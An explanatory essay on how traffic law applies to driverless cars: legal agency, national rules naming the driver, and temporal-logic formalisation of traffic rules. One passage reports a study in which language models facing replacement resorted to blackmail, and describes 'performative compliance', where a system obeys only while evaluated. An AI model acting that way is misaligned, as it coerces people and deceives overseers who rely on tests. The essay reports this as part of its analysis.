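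Many legal rules require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and the law generally counts a bodily movement as a person's act only if it is voluntary. If machines have no mental states, they apparently cannot break such rules. This objection is weaker for driving than for fraud, because courts in many countries convict drivers of speeding without proof that they knew how fast they were going. Voluntariness also has a rough equivalent in a self-driving car. Crossing a solid line because a tyre burst differs from crossing it because the planner selected that path, and the car's records should show which happened.

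Other traffic offences do depend on knowledge. A law against leaving the scene of a crash may apply only to a driver who knew, or should have known, that somebody was hurt. *Law-Following AI* offers several replies to the objection, including that many legally relevant mental states may be functional. An intention, for example, may consist largely in a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what would thwart it. A system could have that disposition without feeling anything. In this sense a car intends to pass the van if it selects a path around the van and keeps adjusting its steering to follow it.

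They also point out that courts cannot observe human minds and must infer intent from outward evidence. One rule they consider is that an AI system "knows" any information it received as input while running. The Cruise car's failure to detect the woman underneath it shows why such a rule would have to be drafted carefully. Suppose that in a similar crash a camera recorded the victim's legs, but the software did not identify a person. Under the input rule, the car would "know" about her, although we would not say that a human knows about everything in their field of view. Under a rule based on the objects the software identified, the car would not "know" about her, but that rule would reward a company for poor detection. Asking what the car should have detected avoids both problems, but it requires deciding what counts as reasonable care.

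The available evidence may be better for a driverless car than for a human driver. A car built from separate modules can record which objects it detected, what it predicted and which paths it compared. A car that runs on a single trained network provides less readable evidence. Interpretability research may help, since it tries to relate the internal workings of such networks to concepts humans understand.

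If none of this works, they suggest that lawmakers could write separate offences with no mental element for machines. A machine would commit such an offence if it did the outward act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This would change the law of fraud a lot but traffic law only a little, since most traffic rules already concern outward behaviour.

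### What computer scientists mean by a normative agent

Computer scientists came to these questions while designing systems in which many programs or robots interact. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, require that agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". The system's rules also specify how far the agents may change the norms. Boella and his colleagues treat norms as soft constraints, because not every agent will comply and the system has to monitor breaches and respond to them. Other designers have argued that it can be useful for an agent to break a norm deliberately, and have built norms into how an agent forms goals and chooses between plans.

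In the strict sense, a normative agent represents norms, can comply with or violate them, and reacts to violations. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) uses a broader definition, which covers any autonomous system that has a body and obeys, or tries to obey, ethical or social guidelines. These norms are separate from the system's mission. A car's mission might be to reach another city, while its norms restrict how it gets there. Most self-driving cars would meet the broader definition, but whether they meet the stricter one depends on how engineers built them.

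A car may represent norms explicitly. Its map can store a 50 km/h limit for the street and mark the centre line as solid, and its planner can look these up. A network that learned to drive from recordings of human drivers may instead slow down in the right places without containing anything an engineer could identify as the speed limit. Shea-Blymyer calls this implicit modelling of norms and points out that it gives designers no clear way to reason about the norms or predict how new training data will change them. If the city lowers the limit to 30, an engineer can update the first car by changing a number in its map, but may have to retrain the network and test whether it learned the new limit.

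A car can choose between complying and violating if its planner assigns a penalty to crossing the line and compares it with the penalty for waiting behind the van. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes a related idea from economics, in which norms restrict the behaviour that a utility function would otherwise produce. The car has no such choice if its software rules out every path across the line. Even when the planner compares penalties, the arithmetic would be the same if the number stood for tyre wear, so it is debatable whether the car is deciding whether to follow a *norm*.

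Much therefore depends on what the system does after a breach. A car that detects it is doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone will slow down, but a thermostat corrects the temperature in much the same way. A system that treated the excess as a violation might record it as one, report it, or take on some further task because of it. In current robotaxi services, people do much of this. Remote staff respond to crashes, engineers change the software, and the company reports to regulators. So a company and its fleet together fit the computer scientists' description better than a single car does.

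### Compliance under test

Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could recognise AI agents as legal actors. She mainly doubts whether engineers can make them follow the law reliably. A system that optimises for the wording of a rule may satisfy it while defeating its purpose. For instance, a car might halt at a stop sign for a tenth of a second, which arguably complies with the wording but leaves no time to check for traffic. A system that aims at the purpose, she argues, needs the kind of moral and social judgement that its designers hoped to avoid by choosing law as the standard. Traffic rules are an easier case than law in general, though, because their purposes are narrower. An engineer can require a stop long enough to observe the junction without settling any deep question about values.

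She is also concerned about "performative compliance", in which an agent appears to follow the law while someone is evaluating it but stops once oversight weakens. She cites a 2025 study in which Anthropic, an AI developer, placed 16 language models in simulated companies where the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals. By her account, every major model engaged in some harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, and explicit instructions against it were only partly effective.

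Those models could reason in words about their situation. A planner that only scores possible paths doesn't represent a regulator and so can't try to deceive one, but the car can still behave differently under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An honest manufacturer could have a milder version of this problem if its driving network performed better on a test track that resembled its training data than on an unfamiliar street. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated testing in varied conditions, monitoring after approval and the power to restrict a system. That advice seems right for cars whether or not they are legal actors, particularly since one update can change how an entire fleet drives.

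### Hart and Kelsen

Legal philosophers disagree about what it takes for a norm to apply to someone, and two of the best-known accounts suggest opposite answers for machines. H. L. A. Hart distinguished between observing that people follow a rule and accepting it as a standard for one's own conduct and that of others. He called this acceptance the internal point of view. In one of his examples, an outside observer of a traffic light may learn that red is a sign that traffic will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. A driver who accepts the rule treats the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising those who don't.

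A self-driving car's prediction software treats a red light as evidence that other cars will stop, as Hart's observer does. Its planner makes the car itself stop, as a driver who accepts the rule would. But the car doesn't regard its own past conduct as wrong or think other drivers deserve criticism. If a norm can apply only to those who can take Hart's internal point of view, traffic law doesn't apply to the car itself.

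*Law-Following AI* contrasts the attitude Hart described with that of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who cares about the law only because it helps him predict what will happen to him. A planner that breaks the speed limit whenever the expected fine is less than the time saved is worth resembles the bad man. The paper's partial answer is that engineers can instead design a system to *act* as if it accepted the rules, whatever its mental states.

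Hart did not say that a rule binds only those who accept it. The bad man has legal obligations too, even if he is indifferent to them. To exclude the car, one therefore has to add to Hart's account the condition that an addressee must at least be *able* to accept rules. This condition is plausible, because the law usually guides people by giving them standards they can understand and apply.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's *Pure Theory of Law* defines a legal person as a point to which the law imputes acts, duties and rights. When a company's director signs a contract, for example, the law treats the company as having signed. Kelsen thought that even an individual human, considered as a legal person, is a bundle of duties and rights, distinct from the living human being. He also held that the one whose conduct counts as an offence need not be the one who suffers the penalty. On this account,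 a statute could treat a driverless car's crossing of a solid line as the car's own offence and fine the company responsible for the car.

Kelsen would not have accepted this as a description of modern law. He held that modern legal systems regulate only human behaviour, and that a company's duties are ultimately duties of the humans who act for it. But he did not think law had to be limited in this way, and gave the example of a court in ancient Athens that tried stones and spears that had killed someone. If imputation is enough, a legislature could give legal duties to a car, but it could also give them to a stone. Kelsen's account doesn't explain why the car is the better candidate. The explanation has to come from what the car can do, in particular its ability to detect that a rule applies and change its path in response.

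## Whom does the law treat as the driver?

Under Kelsen's account, a legislature can impute driving to almost anyone or anything, and legislatures have chosen differently. Suppose a police officer sees the car with the empty front seat cross the solid line to pass the van. The officer would have to address the ticket differently in Alabama, Texas, Britain and Germany, and in some places might find nobody to address it to.

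Traffic codes from before driverless cars rarely settle who counts as the driver, because legislators assumed a human would be at the wheel. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table of state laws from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, lists 14 US states with no rules specific to such vehicles. In those states, who counts as the driver depends on how courts interpret "driver" or "operator" in the ordinary traffic code.

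### Must every vehicle have a driver?

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, to which most European countries belong, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person who drives. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* sets out a strict reading under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so some automated vehicles have none. Because the treaty binds states rather than road users, a driverless taxi would not itself violate it, but a country that allowed the taxi on the road might be breaching its obligations to the other parties.

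The parties dealt with this by adding Article 34 bis. Under its text, set out in the UK Government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), the requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument and domestic legislation on operation. According to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Chapter XI*, the amendment was proposed in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022. It took effect that July.

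Article 34 bis lets a country treat the requirement for a vehicle to have a driver as met even when nobody fills that role, but it does not make the software the driver. The country then has to decide who takes over the driver's duties. The article has this effect only within that country's borders. If a robotaxi that lawfully has no driver in Germany entered a neighbouring country with no such legislation, the original requirement would apply in full.

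The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and its best-known official statement on the meaning of "driver" concerns vehicle equipment. NHTSA's vehicle design standards defined the driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control. That definition fit nobody in the car Google was developing, which had no steering wheel or pedals. In a letter to Google of 4 February 2016, NHTSA agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

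This interpretation solved only some of Google's problems. One standard required the brakes to be operated by foot, which software cannot do, so Google would have needed an exemption or a change to the rule. In 2022 NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards to accommodate vehicles without manual controls. In the letter, the agency interpreted federal equipment rules. It did not make software a legal driver in general, though the letter is sometimes cited as if it had. Nor did the agency decide who is fined for crossing a solid line, which is mainly a matter for the states.

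### Alabama: the system is the operator

Alabama law treats the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver. Under the Alabama Code's *When automated driving system deemed to be operator of an ADS-equipped vehicle* (2024), in force since October 2024, the ADS "shall be deemed to be the operator" when it is engaged and solely responsible for driving, it is operated and maintained as the manufacturer intended, and the vehicle has not issued a request for a human to intervene. The rule applies when officials assess compliance with traffic law, unless the context requires otherwise.

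In the earlier notation, this gives O(ADS, state, the car stays behind the line). An officer who sees the car cross the line knows which rule applies and that the ADS broke it. But the ADS owns nothing, and the section sets the standard of conduct without naming anyone who can pay a fine. A prosecutor would have to find that person elsewhere in Alabama law.

A pedestrian injured by the car is in a better position, because Alabama requires insurance. According to IIHS, the minimum is $100,000 for a private Level 4 or 5 car, $1 million for one operated by a commercial entity, and $2 million for an automated commercial motor vehicle. But liability insurance normally pays only once somebody is liable, so the pedestrian may still have to show that the owner or manufacturer was at fault or sold a defective product. Liability insurance doesn't normally cover traffic fines.

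The three conditions can also leave the role of operator unfilled. If the owner neglects the sensor cleaning that the manufacturer prescribes, the maintenance condition fails and the ADS is no longer deemed the operator, although it is still driving and the front seat is still empty. This may be meant to stop careless owners from blaming the software, but the section does not make the owner the operator instead.

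The condition about requests to intervene causes a problem at Level 3 because Alabama's section provides no grace period. Suppose the person in the front seat takes ten seconds to put down a book and grip the wheel. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 139 metres in that time, and the ADS drives that whole distance after the law has stopped treating it as the operator.

### Texas: from the owner to the system

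Texas has tried two solutions. One, in the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2017), treated "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator solely for assessing compliance with traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the vehicle. It also treated the system as licensed to drive.

That version named somebody who could pay, but the owner of an ADS can be hard to identify. People who buy a car with driving software often own the hardware but only license the software. If one company owned the hardware and another owned the software, a court would have had to decide which of them owned "the system".

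The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced this arrangement. When an ADS is engaged, the system now "is the operator of the vehicle" for purposes that include, but are no longer limited to, assessing compliance with traffic law. The legislature also deleted the fiction that the system was licensed, and an automated vehicle now needs neither a licence nor a licensed human driver. Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation. The Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators* (2026) confirms that this wording took effect on 1 September 2025.

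Texas thus separates the offender from whoever pays the penalty, as Kelsen thought a legal system could. The car, as its own operator, breaks the rule, and the robotaxi company gets the ticket. One additional sentence makes Texas's law much better than Alabama's.

The section still does not specify who receives a ticket when a Level 3 car has its ADS engaged. The rule that makes the ADS the operator covers any motor vehicle with an engaged ADS, and the bill's definition of an ADS includes Level 3. But the rule on citations covers only an "automated motor vehicle", which means one capable of Level 4 or 5. A court might well send the ticket to the person in the front seat, but it would need some other legal basis.

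Private owners object instead that they are penalised for software they did not write and cannot correct. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that individually owned vehicles for personal use need no authorisation. If such a car crosses a solid line while its owner is asleep in the back, the owner gets the ticket. Ticketing the owner is easy, since the police can look up the number plate, but it penalises the wrong party if the aim is better driving.

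Companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver have needed an authorisation since 28 May 2026. Operating without one is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence. The applicant states in writing that its vehicles can comply with traffic law, record data and stop safely if the ADS fails. The department must approve any complete application, so the state relies heavily on what the company declares.

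The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, which under the statute means that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles describes itself as unlikely to act in lesser cases. A fleet that crossed solid lines every day without hurting anybody would collect tickets but would probably keep its authorisation. (California has its own instrument for such cases, a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.)

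Some of the bill's wording places duties on the vehicle more directly. After a collision, the vehicle, someone acting for it, or any human driver must follow the state's crash rules, which include giving information and helping the injured. Letting someone act for the vehicle makes these duties workable when the car is empty, but the bill doesn't specify who that person is. It might be a remote operator, a member of the support staff or an owner at home.

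For ride-hailing, the bill extends the word "driver" to automated vehicles except where a provision "by its nature reasonably applies only to a human driver". A ban on drinking before a shift would clearly fall within the exception. A duty to help a passenger with a wheelchair would be harder to classify, because a car can't lift a wheelchair but a company can design a vehicle with a ramp.

### A company that volunteers to be the driver

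The *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), drafted by the Uniform Law Commission as a model for the American states, makes a company the operator instead of the software. The company declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. If the state recognises the declaration, this "automated-driving provider" becomes the "exclusive driver" and "exclusive operator" of those vehicles whenever they drive themselves. The formula becomes O(provider, state, the car stays behind the line), and the provider is a legal person that can receive and pay a fine.

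The provider can be any company that comes forward and meets the statute's technical and legal requirements, whether it is the software developer, the manufacturer, a parts supplier, a fleet operator or an insurer. To encourage companies to come forward, the act lets an owner register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it, and an unregistered vehicle may not use public roads. The state therefore doesn't have to work out after a crash which company was driving.

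The act also avoids Alabama's problem with requests to intervene. Once automated operation begins, it lasts until a human driver or operator other than the provider ends it. If the car issues a request to intervene and nobody responds, the provider is still the driver for those 139 metres and beyond.

One weakness is that the arrangement depends on the provider staying in business. If the provider closed, a car's owner would need another company to vouch for unfamiliar software before registering the car again, and might not find one. The act is also only a model, with legal force where a legislature adopts it. It does not cover test vehicles or remote driving, in which a human steers from a distance. And it defines "driver" for the vehicle code, so an injured pedestrian may still have to argue that a breach by this corporate driver amounts to negligence.

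The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also relies on a company that vouches for the car, but does not call the company the driver. A vehicle qualifies for authorisation if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The government's safety principles for this test must aim at the standard of careful and competent human drivers. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or developer, is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must be of good repute and have sound finances.

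Under the Act, a car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. It commits an infraction when it does something that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if an individual were in control. This is close to what O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach. Parliament imagines a human driver to classify the car's movements, then gives the duties to companies. Parliament also accepts that an authorised car will sometimes break a rule. This makes the test more realistic than requiring perfect compliance, but harder to apply, because someone has to decide how many crossings of a solid line per million kilometres are too many.

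If a person is in position to take control while such a car drives itself, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge and gives them immunity from offences arising from how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it crosses the solid line. The immunity can end after the car issues a handover demand, but only once the time to respond has run out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

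On the street with the van, the front seat is empty, so there is no user-in-charge and a licensed operator must oversee the journey. After an infraction, regulators can order the company responsible to correct the fault, make amends or pay a penalty, but the company is not guilty of the driving offence that a human would have committed. It does commit a crime if it withholds or falsifies safety information, which resembles the offence for which Cruise paid its fine in the United States.

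Parliament had already dealt with injuries differently in 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian need not identify a careless engineer, though the pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The main gap in the 2024 Act is that its full system is not yet operating. The government planned to have it running in 2026, but in 2025 postponed this to late 2027.

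### Germany: no driver, but a supervisor

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, allow a car to drive without a driver in an approved area. The car must have equipment that can by itself comply with the traffic rules directed at drivers. Prakken argued that the question of how the car must behave remains, whoever counts as the driver. German legislators likewise kept the content of the driver's duties and required the vehicle to be technically able to fulfil them.

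Three parties share the other duties. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the requirements, and assess and guard against risks such as electronic attacks. The keeper, the person or company that runs the car for its own account, must maintain it and arrange for supervision. The "technical supervisor" is a human who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor need not watch the journey continuously, but must respond when the car signals a need.

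If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, usually by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, but the car must refuse even an approved one if it would endanger anyone. The same section covers how designers should treat different kinds of unavoidable harm.

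A human therefore decides whether to go round the van, and can be at fault for deciding badly. If the car mistakes the solid line for a broken one and crosses on its own, no human has clearly made that decision. German traffic fines generally depend on a person's intention or negligence, but the keeper may have maintained the sensors perfectly, and the supervisor received no request. Officials can act against the vehicle's approval, which seems a better response to a software fault than a fine, but the crossing itself may go unpunished.

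Under German law, a victim has little need to sue a driver, because the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, except in cases of force majeure. Liability for injury or death is usually limited to €5 million per event, but the legislature doubled the limit to €10 million for harm from automated and autonomous driving functions. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

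German law treats Level 3 differently. Under a 2017 amendment, the person who activates the automated function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over. Two cars with similar software could make the same crossing, and only one would legally have a human driver.

### France: criminal liability for the manufacturer

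France's ordinance of 14 April 2021 lifts the driver's criminal responsibility for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres while an automated driving system is in control under its conditions of use. The driver must still be able to respond to a request to take over, and loses this protection if they ignore one.

Since September 2022, the manufacturer can be criminally liable for unintentionally causing death or injury while the system is in control, if a prosecutor proves fault. Prosecution is a more serious threat to a company than a fine the size of a parking ticket, but it is harder to carry out. If the car hits the pedestrian behind the van, the prosecutor has to connect the injury to a failure in design, testing or monitoring. This rule does not by itself settle who pays when the car crosses the line and nobody is hurt. Under a 1985 law, the insurer of the vehicle's driver or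 keeper compensates injured pedestrians in nearly all cases, without proof of fault.

| Law | Who or what is the driver or operator? | Who faces a sanction for the crossing? | Who pays an injured pedestrian? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | The ADS, on three conditions | The section names nobody | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, with compulsory insurance | No payer for fines; no operator if a condition fails |
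| Texas | The ADS | The vehicle's owner or the authorisation holder | Whoever is liable under ordinary law, with compulsory insurance | No recipient for Level 3 tickets; private owners pay for software errors |
| Uniform Act | The provider | The provider | Whoever is liable under the adopting state's law | Binding only where a state adopts it |
| UK, 2024 Act | Nobody, when the car drives itself with the front seat empty | The authorised entity or licensed operator, through a regulator | The insurer, which may then recover the money | Full system due only in late 2027 |
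| Germany, Level 4 | Nobody | The keeper, supervisor or manufacturer, each for its own breach | The keeper and its insurer | An error without a human breach may bring no fine |
| France, with a driver present | The human, but without criminal responsibility for the system's manoeuvres | The manufacturer, if the car kills or injures through the manufacturer's fault | The insurer | Fault is hard to prove; minor breaches need another rule |

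### Federal bills in the United States

Congress may add a national rule for trucks through the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would assume a human driver's duties in the real-time task of driving. This rule resembles the Uniform Act, except that Congress would assign the role to the manufacturer instead of relying on a company to volunteer.

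The bill would not create a new right to sue or change strict liability, comparative fault or the other rules that courts apply after a crash. A victim might point to the manufacturer's new duty as evidence in a negligence claim, but the bill would not decide whether the claim succeeds. The bill would also give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for these trucks. FreightWaves notes that nothing changes on the road until that standard exists.

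A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Despite that title, the full House had not voted. In July the bill's sponsor expected no floor vote before the end of the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). The bill had still not become law on 27 August, when Guthrie (2026) described it in *Build America 250*, about a month before the existing transport programme was due to expire.

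The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, concerns automated vehicles more broadly. Mondaq described it in the spring as pending before another committee. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from banning the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated driving systems. That provision would not by itself determine whom a state should fine when an automated vehicle crosses a solid line.

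### The UN regulation

The UN's new rules place their duties on manufacturers before a car is sold. The UN adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Authorities can refuse approval to a manufacturer that cannot show compliance with traffic rules, but the UN rules do not specify who is responsible if an approved car later breaks those rules.

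The regulation cannot bind anybody before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to its 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the six months end.

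According to the GlobalAutoRegs record of the June session, countries also voted on a parallel text under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. Under that agreement, each country that votes in favour has to put the text through its own rule-making process. NHTSA had asked the American public for comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Neither text replaces national traffic codes, so a manufacturer that sells the same car in several countries has to show that its software can follow each country's rules.

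## How is a traffic rule turned into a constraint?

To show that its software can follow a country's rules, a manufacturer has to translate legal text into something a planner can calculate with. Engineers usually aim for a constraint, which is a condition on the paths and speeds that the car considers. For example, a planner can check by arithmetic whether the speed stays at or below 50 km/h along the whole path. "Give way to pedestrians" becomes a constraint only after somebody decides which positions and speeds count as giving way.

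Car makers have long worked with legal rules that are easier to apply than the rules for drivers. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these technical rules, such as brake standards, with the rules for drivers. A brake manufacturer only has to meet the standard and need not ensure that anyone brakes at the right moment. Drivers have to brake when necessary, and the law states this duty in flexible terms that assume a good deal of knowledge about streets and people. The paper calls this difference the "semantic normative gap". The developer of a driverless car has to bridge it, since the car must do what the drivers' rules require.

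Some of those rules also assume a human body. Under Rule 161 of the UK's Highway Code, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively, but a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors. An engineer translating that rule has to work from its purpose, which is knowing what is behind the car.

### Prakken's three designs

Prakken compares three ways to make a car conform to traffic law. One is regimentation, which means building a car that cannot break the rules. Engineers can verify such a design before the car drives, for example by model checking, in which a program searches the system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a rule. Verification can guarantee compliance, but only in situations the engineers have modelled, and nobody can list everything that happens on a public street.

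In the reasoning design, the car stores an explicit representation of traffic law and works out during the drive whether a manoeuvre is lawful. It can then handle combinations of rules that no engineer considered individually. Prakken thinks the logical part is manageable, because the traffic code is short, fairly stable and made up mostly of if-then rules with known exceptions. Dutch drivers, for instance, must keep right except in a motorway traffic jam or when an officer directs them elsewhere. A programmer can write this as "keep right unless an exception applies" and list the exceptions.

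The wording of traffic rules makes them hard to turn into constraints. Logic cannot determine whether a manoeuvre "causes danger", and he finds the Dutch case law too sparse and varied for a program to derive reliable driving advice from it. McLachlan and colleagues also object that legal reasoning would take too much computation for split-second decisions.

In the training design, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples, without any legal reasoning. In 2016 Google described its approach in roughly this way, saying that it gave the car basic abilities to detect other road users and then a lot of practice. Training suits tasks that people do easily but can't define, such as recognising that somebody is about to step off the kerb. But it doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour, so developers have to rely on tests, often against a "play book" of scenarios. If the play book leaves out part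 of the traffic code, the omission is hard to notice.

Prakken argues that engineers need a formal statement of the law under all three designs, even if the car never consults it. One usually cannot tell from a single rule whether a manoeuvre is lawful, because another rule may create an exception or take priority. Whoever verifies a regimented car or marks a trained car's test results therefore has to reason with the whole code. The designs are also easy to combine. For example, a trained network can propose a path, and a separate program can reject it if it violates a constraint.

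### Two rules in temporal logic

Traffic rules often concern the order of events, so engineers tend to write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true over time. The speed limit is the simplest case:

G(v ≤ 50)

Here v is the car's speed in km/h, and "v ≤ 50" is true or false at each moment. G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets holds now and at every later moment. If the car goes 51 km/h for a tenth of a second, the formula is false for the whole drive.

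The duty to give way at a crossing takes more symbols:

G((on ∨ entering) → (¬enter W clear))

The proposition "on" is true when a pedestrian is on the crossing, "entering" when a pedestrian is entering it, "enter" when the car drives onto it, and "clear" when the crossing is clear. The symbol ∨ means "or", → means "if ... then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until". The formula means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on or entering the crossing, the car does not enter until the crossing is clear.

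Small choices in such formulas can change whether a car counts as breaking the rule. W is the weak form of "until", which allows for the crossing never becoming clear. Textbooks more often use a strong form, U, which requires the awaited event to happen eventually. With U in the formula, the car would violate the rule if a pedestrian stood on the crossing until the recording ended, even if the car had waited the whole time.

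The formula also counts a violation when the car cannot avoid one. If a pedestrian steps out three metres in front of a car doing 30 km/h, the car cannot brake in time to stay off the crossing. Lawmakers sometimes write an exception for such cases into the rule. The Dutch rule on yellow lights, for example, requires drivers to stop unless they are so close that they cannot reasonably do so. Engineers can add a similar condition to the "if" part of the formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends this structure, in which a premise describes the situation and any exceptions, and a conclusion states what the car must do. Whether the pedestrian rule should have such an exception is a legal question, since a driver who cannot stop may have approached too fast.

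The logic used so far, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but not how long they last. *TR2MTL* (2024) explains that this makes it unsuitable for rules with durations. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals, so G[0,3](standstill) means "the car stands still throughout the next three seconds".

Some versions of temporal logic also measure by how much a car satisfies or violates a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this as an advantage of the method. A car that peaks at 47 km/h in a 50 km/h zone satisfies the speed rule with a margin of 3, and one that peaks at 54 has a margin of −4. An engineer can use these margins to find near misses that a true-or-false result would not show.

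### What counts as "entering" and "clear"?

The propositions in the formula for the crossing contain the same open-textured words as the law. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first codify a rule, which fixes its logical structure, and then concretise it by defining each proposition in terms of position, speed and acceleration. They use Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generate monitoring code from the result. Such a proof can show that the code matches the engineers' definition of a word, but not that a court would define it the same way.

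"Entering" could mean that a pedestrian has one foot on the road, that she is within half a metre of the kerb and walking towards it, or that the prediction software estimates at least a 30 per cent chance that she will be on the crossing within two seconds. A woman who stands at the kerb reading her phone may count as entering under the last definition, depending on the software, but not under the other two. If the threshold is too low, the car stops for people who don't want to cross and holds up the traffic behind. If it is too high, the car drives past people it should have yielded to.

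"Clear" is harder to define on the street with the van. The word might require the whole crossing to be empty or only the half in front of the car. More importantly, an engineer could define it as "the sensors detect nobody on the crossing" or as "the sensors can see the whole crossing and nobody is there". Under the first definition, a crossing hidden by the van counts as clear. Both definitions would pass every test in which the car has an open view.

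Prakken points out that engineers need only a policy that keeps the car's behaviour lawful, not one that captures the full meaning of such a term. He suggests that governments and manufacturers could agree on standards for this, perhaps with the help of insurers. A car that treats everyone within a metre of the kerb as entering will stop more often than the law requires, which is usually harmless. But Dutch law also prohibits impeding traffic, and a car that stops for every bystander on a shopping street might do that.

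### German motorway rules and recorded drivers

Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich has carried out one of the more complete formalisation projects. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates a set of German motorway rules into metric temporal logic in four steps. The researchers first extracted the rules from the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and a legal commentary. They then rewrote each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined reusable building blocks, such as "in the same lane" and "in front of", and finally they combined these into logical formulas.

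Most of the legal judgement went into the definitions. A car is "in congestion" if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing no more than 10 km/h. Read literally, this definition excludes the first three cars in a traffic jam. Braking is "abrupt" if it exceeds 2 m/s², and it is unnecessary unless the vehicle in front gives the car a reason to brake. A hard stop for a pedestrian in an otherwise empty lane would therefore count as unnecessary. This hardly matters on a motorway, where pedestrians are banned, but an engineer could not reuse the definition on the street with the van.

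Maierhofer and colleagues then checked the formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | How the formula makes it measurable | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard; 3 seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in | 62.9% |
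| Keep to the maximum speed | Limits from signs, vehicle type, field of view and gentle braking for the next sign | 77.9% |
| Don't brake without reason | No unexplained braking beyond 2 m/s² | 94.9% |
| Don't pass on the right | Permitted in dense traffic at up to 20 km/h more than the vehicle on the left | 99.2% |
| Don't impede traffic | Less than 54 km/h below the applicable speed | 99.8% |
| All rules together | Every formula true for the whole recording | 36.6% |

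Three other rules had perfect scores because the situations they cover did not occur in the recordings. These were the rules on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on leaving a lane open for emergency vehicles.

The low score of 36.6% is probably due more to how people drive than to the safe-distance formula. The formula is lenient in one respect, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal brakes. When two cars are both travelling at 120 km/h, the one behind needs a gap of only about 13 metres, whereas German drivers learn to leave about 60. The formula does require a larger gap when the car behind is faster, and because it must "always" hold, one moment too close makes the whole recording fail.

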